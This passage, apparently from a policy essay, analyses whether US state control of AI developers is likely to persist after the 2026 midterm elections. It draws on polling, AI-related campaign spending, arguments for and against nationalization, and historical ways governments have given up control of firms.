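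American officials cannot easily justify taking over AI developers by pointing to China, because Beijing has avoided taking over its own. According to The Cairo Review, it steers them by registering their models, buying and allocating computing power, setting standards and pairing them with state companies. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. Chinese policy documents stress pay, access to computing power and researchers' freedom to change jobs. This suggests, according to the article, that Beijing fears a takeover would drive out talent and slow development. Beijing also has less need to own developers, because it can already tell them what to do. China's example is therefore an argument against state ownership, but it gives little reason to expect competition to end state influence.

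### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, points out that this will let them investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. They could use these powers to find out what is in the unpublished framework for reviewing models. Cutting funding for the reviews would do less, since they need little money.

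Most Democrats who have spoken about AI want firmer rules. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the party should not wait until the 2028 presidential election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a bill in early 2027 with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 that most bills need and the 67 needed to override a veto. They would therefore need President Trump's signature, which Hashim thinks is now more likely but far from certain. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split because its new members agree on little.

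Neither party's voters are pressing for less control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and people in both parties shared this concern. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, although Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead among voters.

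Public ownership also has support on both the left and the right. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey of 1,690 adults in which 69% favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. The question's wording may have affected the answers, and respondents may not have considered the effect on investment. But Republican leaders no longer reliably oppose state ownership, a change that Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) called hypocrisy.

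Campaign money did not help those who wanted lighter rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by political groups focused on AI.

| Groups | Spending | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Industry groups that favour light regulation | $27.9 million | Their main network lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Groups that favour stricter rules | $44.4 million | One network's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost; two others opposed candidates, all of whom lost |

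Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave, since most of the defeated candidates were Republicans. Politicians may still conclude that the industry's money is less dangerous than they feared. Even the losing network wants a federal law, if it overrides state rules. The industry is also divided, with Anthropic giving $40 million to the safety side and OpenAI's president and his wife giving $25 million to the other.

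A change of party is therefore more likely to change the purpose of control than to end it. A Democratic government might move the reviews from the NSA to a civilian agency and test for dangers besides hacking. But it would still need the power to delay releases, and it might keep that power for fear of what developers would do without it. Trump's June order partly resembles the Biden order he had revoked.

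### The case against any control

Thierer opposes both full nationalization and partial stakes. He argues that competition finds better products than officials can, and that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. A government that owned part of a company would have to choose which firms and methods to support, and companies would then spend their effort on pleasing politicians. He cites Kahn's warning that regulators responsible for an industry come to identify the public interest with its existing companies. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

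Thierer's most worrying example comes from the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. Its chairman has threatened their licences over coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump, and Thierer fears that officials would put similar pressure on AI developers.

The best reply draws on Anthropic's decision that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, and its choice of which organisations could use it. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that does this has accepted the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to be ordinary products. Without a public authority, a company with money at stake decides alone who gets such a model. Competition makes this worse, because a rival can profit by releasing what a cautious developer holds back, and if an attack follows, a tax or a fine cannot undo it.

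This reply justifies a power to delay particular dangerous models, under published criteria and with appeals to a court, but it does not justify public ownership. A government with $110 billion of Anthropic's shares could lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models, which would weaken its review. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous cannot be left to oligarchs. But full ownership would make the conflict of interest worse, because the state would be judging its own product.

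### Ways out

In the past, governments gave up control of firms more readily when something forced them to decide whether to keep it, or made it easy to give up. The measures that now apply to AI developers contain few provisions that do either.

| Exit device | Earlier example | AI measures in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | US price control, 1946 | The government has announced none |
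| Promise to sell | US bank and car shares | None for the proposed stakes |
| Ready buyers | AIG and Citigroup | Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so a stake would be easy to sell |
| Regular public reports | The 2008 rescue programme | None on the review framework, which is itself secret |
| Outside authority | The European Commission | Courts, if a developer is willing to sue |
| Recognisable end | The Second World War | None, because each new model may bring new dangers |
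| Repeal without Congress | Biden's AI order | A president can revoke the June order and memorandum |

The last device is the strongest one that AI measures have. A president could end the reviews with a signature, without finding a buyer or compensating anyone. But the Treasury and FHFA could also have released Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without a new law, and they have not. Even after a repeal, developers might keep consulting officials if they still feared an export order.

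A law on reviews would be harder to undo. In ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026), the political scientist David Primo says that a regulatory system is "really hard to change" once it is entrenched. An expiry date would do most to loosen state control if the law came up for renewal during a deadlock like the one that ended price control in 1946. Trump and the new Congress will probably disagree about AI for the next two years, but none of the present measures is due to expire in that time.
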